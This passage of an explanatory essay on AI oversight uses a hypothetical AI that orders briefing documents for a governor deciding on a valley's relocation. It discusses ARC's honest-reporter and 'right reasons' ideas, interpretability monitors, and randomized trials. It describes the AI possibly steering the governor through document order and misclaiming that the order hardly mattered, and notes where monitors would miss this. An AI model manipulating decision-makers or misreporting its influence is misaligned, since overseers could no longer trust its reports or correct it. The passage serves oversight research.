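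Even an honest reporter of this kind might not reveal a manufactured verdict. It could tell the governor whether the villagers were alive and whether the camera was working. But Christiano and colleagues say it couldn't distinguish random noise from a clever plan that works for reasons people don't understand. They doubt their methods could handle that more ambitious task, so they turned to comparing many possible worlds.

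Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* lists a related tool as an optional part of its plan. The tool would determine whether a model's outputs look good "for the right reasons," and could be very useful for detecting an AI that arranged a clear file because it expected the order to produce relocation. The plan also requires a well-defined function for scoring outputs or states of the world. For the valley, designers would have to write that function before they knew whether relocation or defences should score higher.

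A monitor that could translate the AI's internal activity into text might catch the AI planning to use the dossier to change the governor's mind. But if the AI put the dossier first for clarity, or out of a habit acquired in training, there would be no such plan to find.

The AI's claims about other paths are easier to test across many governors. Staff could randomly give 100 governors the dossier first and another 100 the testimony first. If the true difference in the chance of relocation was 0.5, the measured difference would usually fall between about 0.38 and 0.62, which is precise enough to refute an AI's claim that reading order hardly mattered. But each governor can read the documents for the first time only once, so the trial couldn't confirm what any one of them would have decided in the other order.
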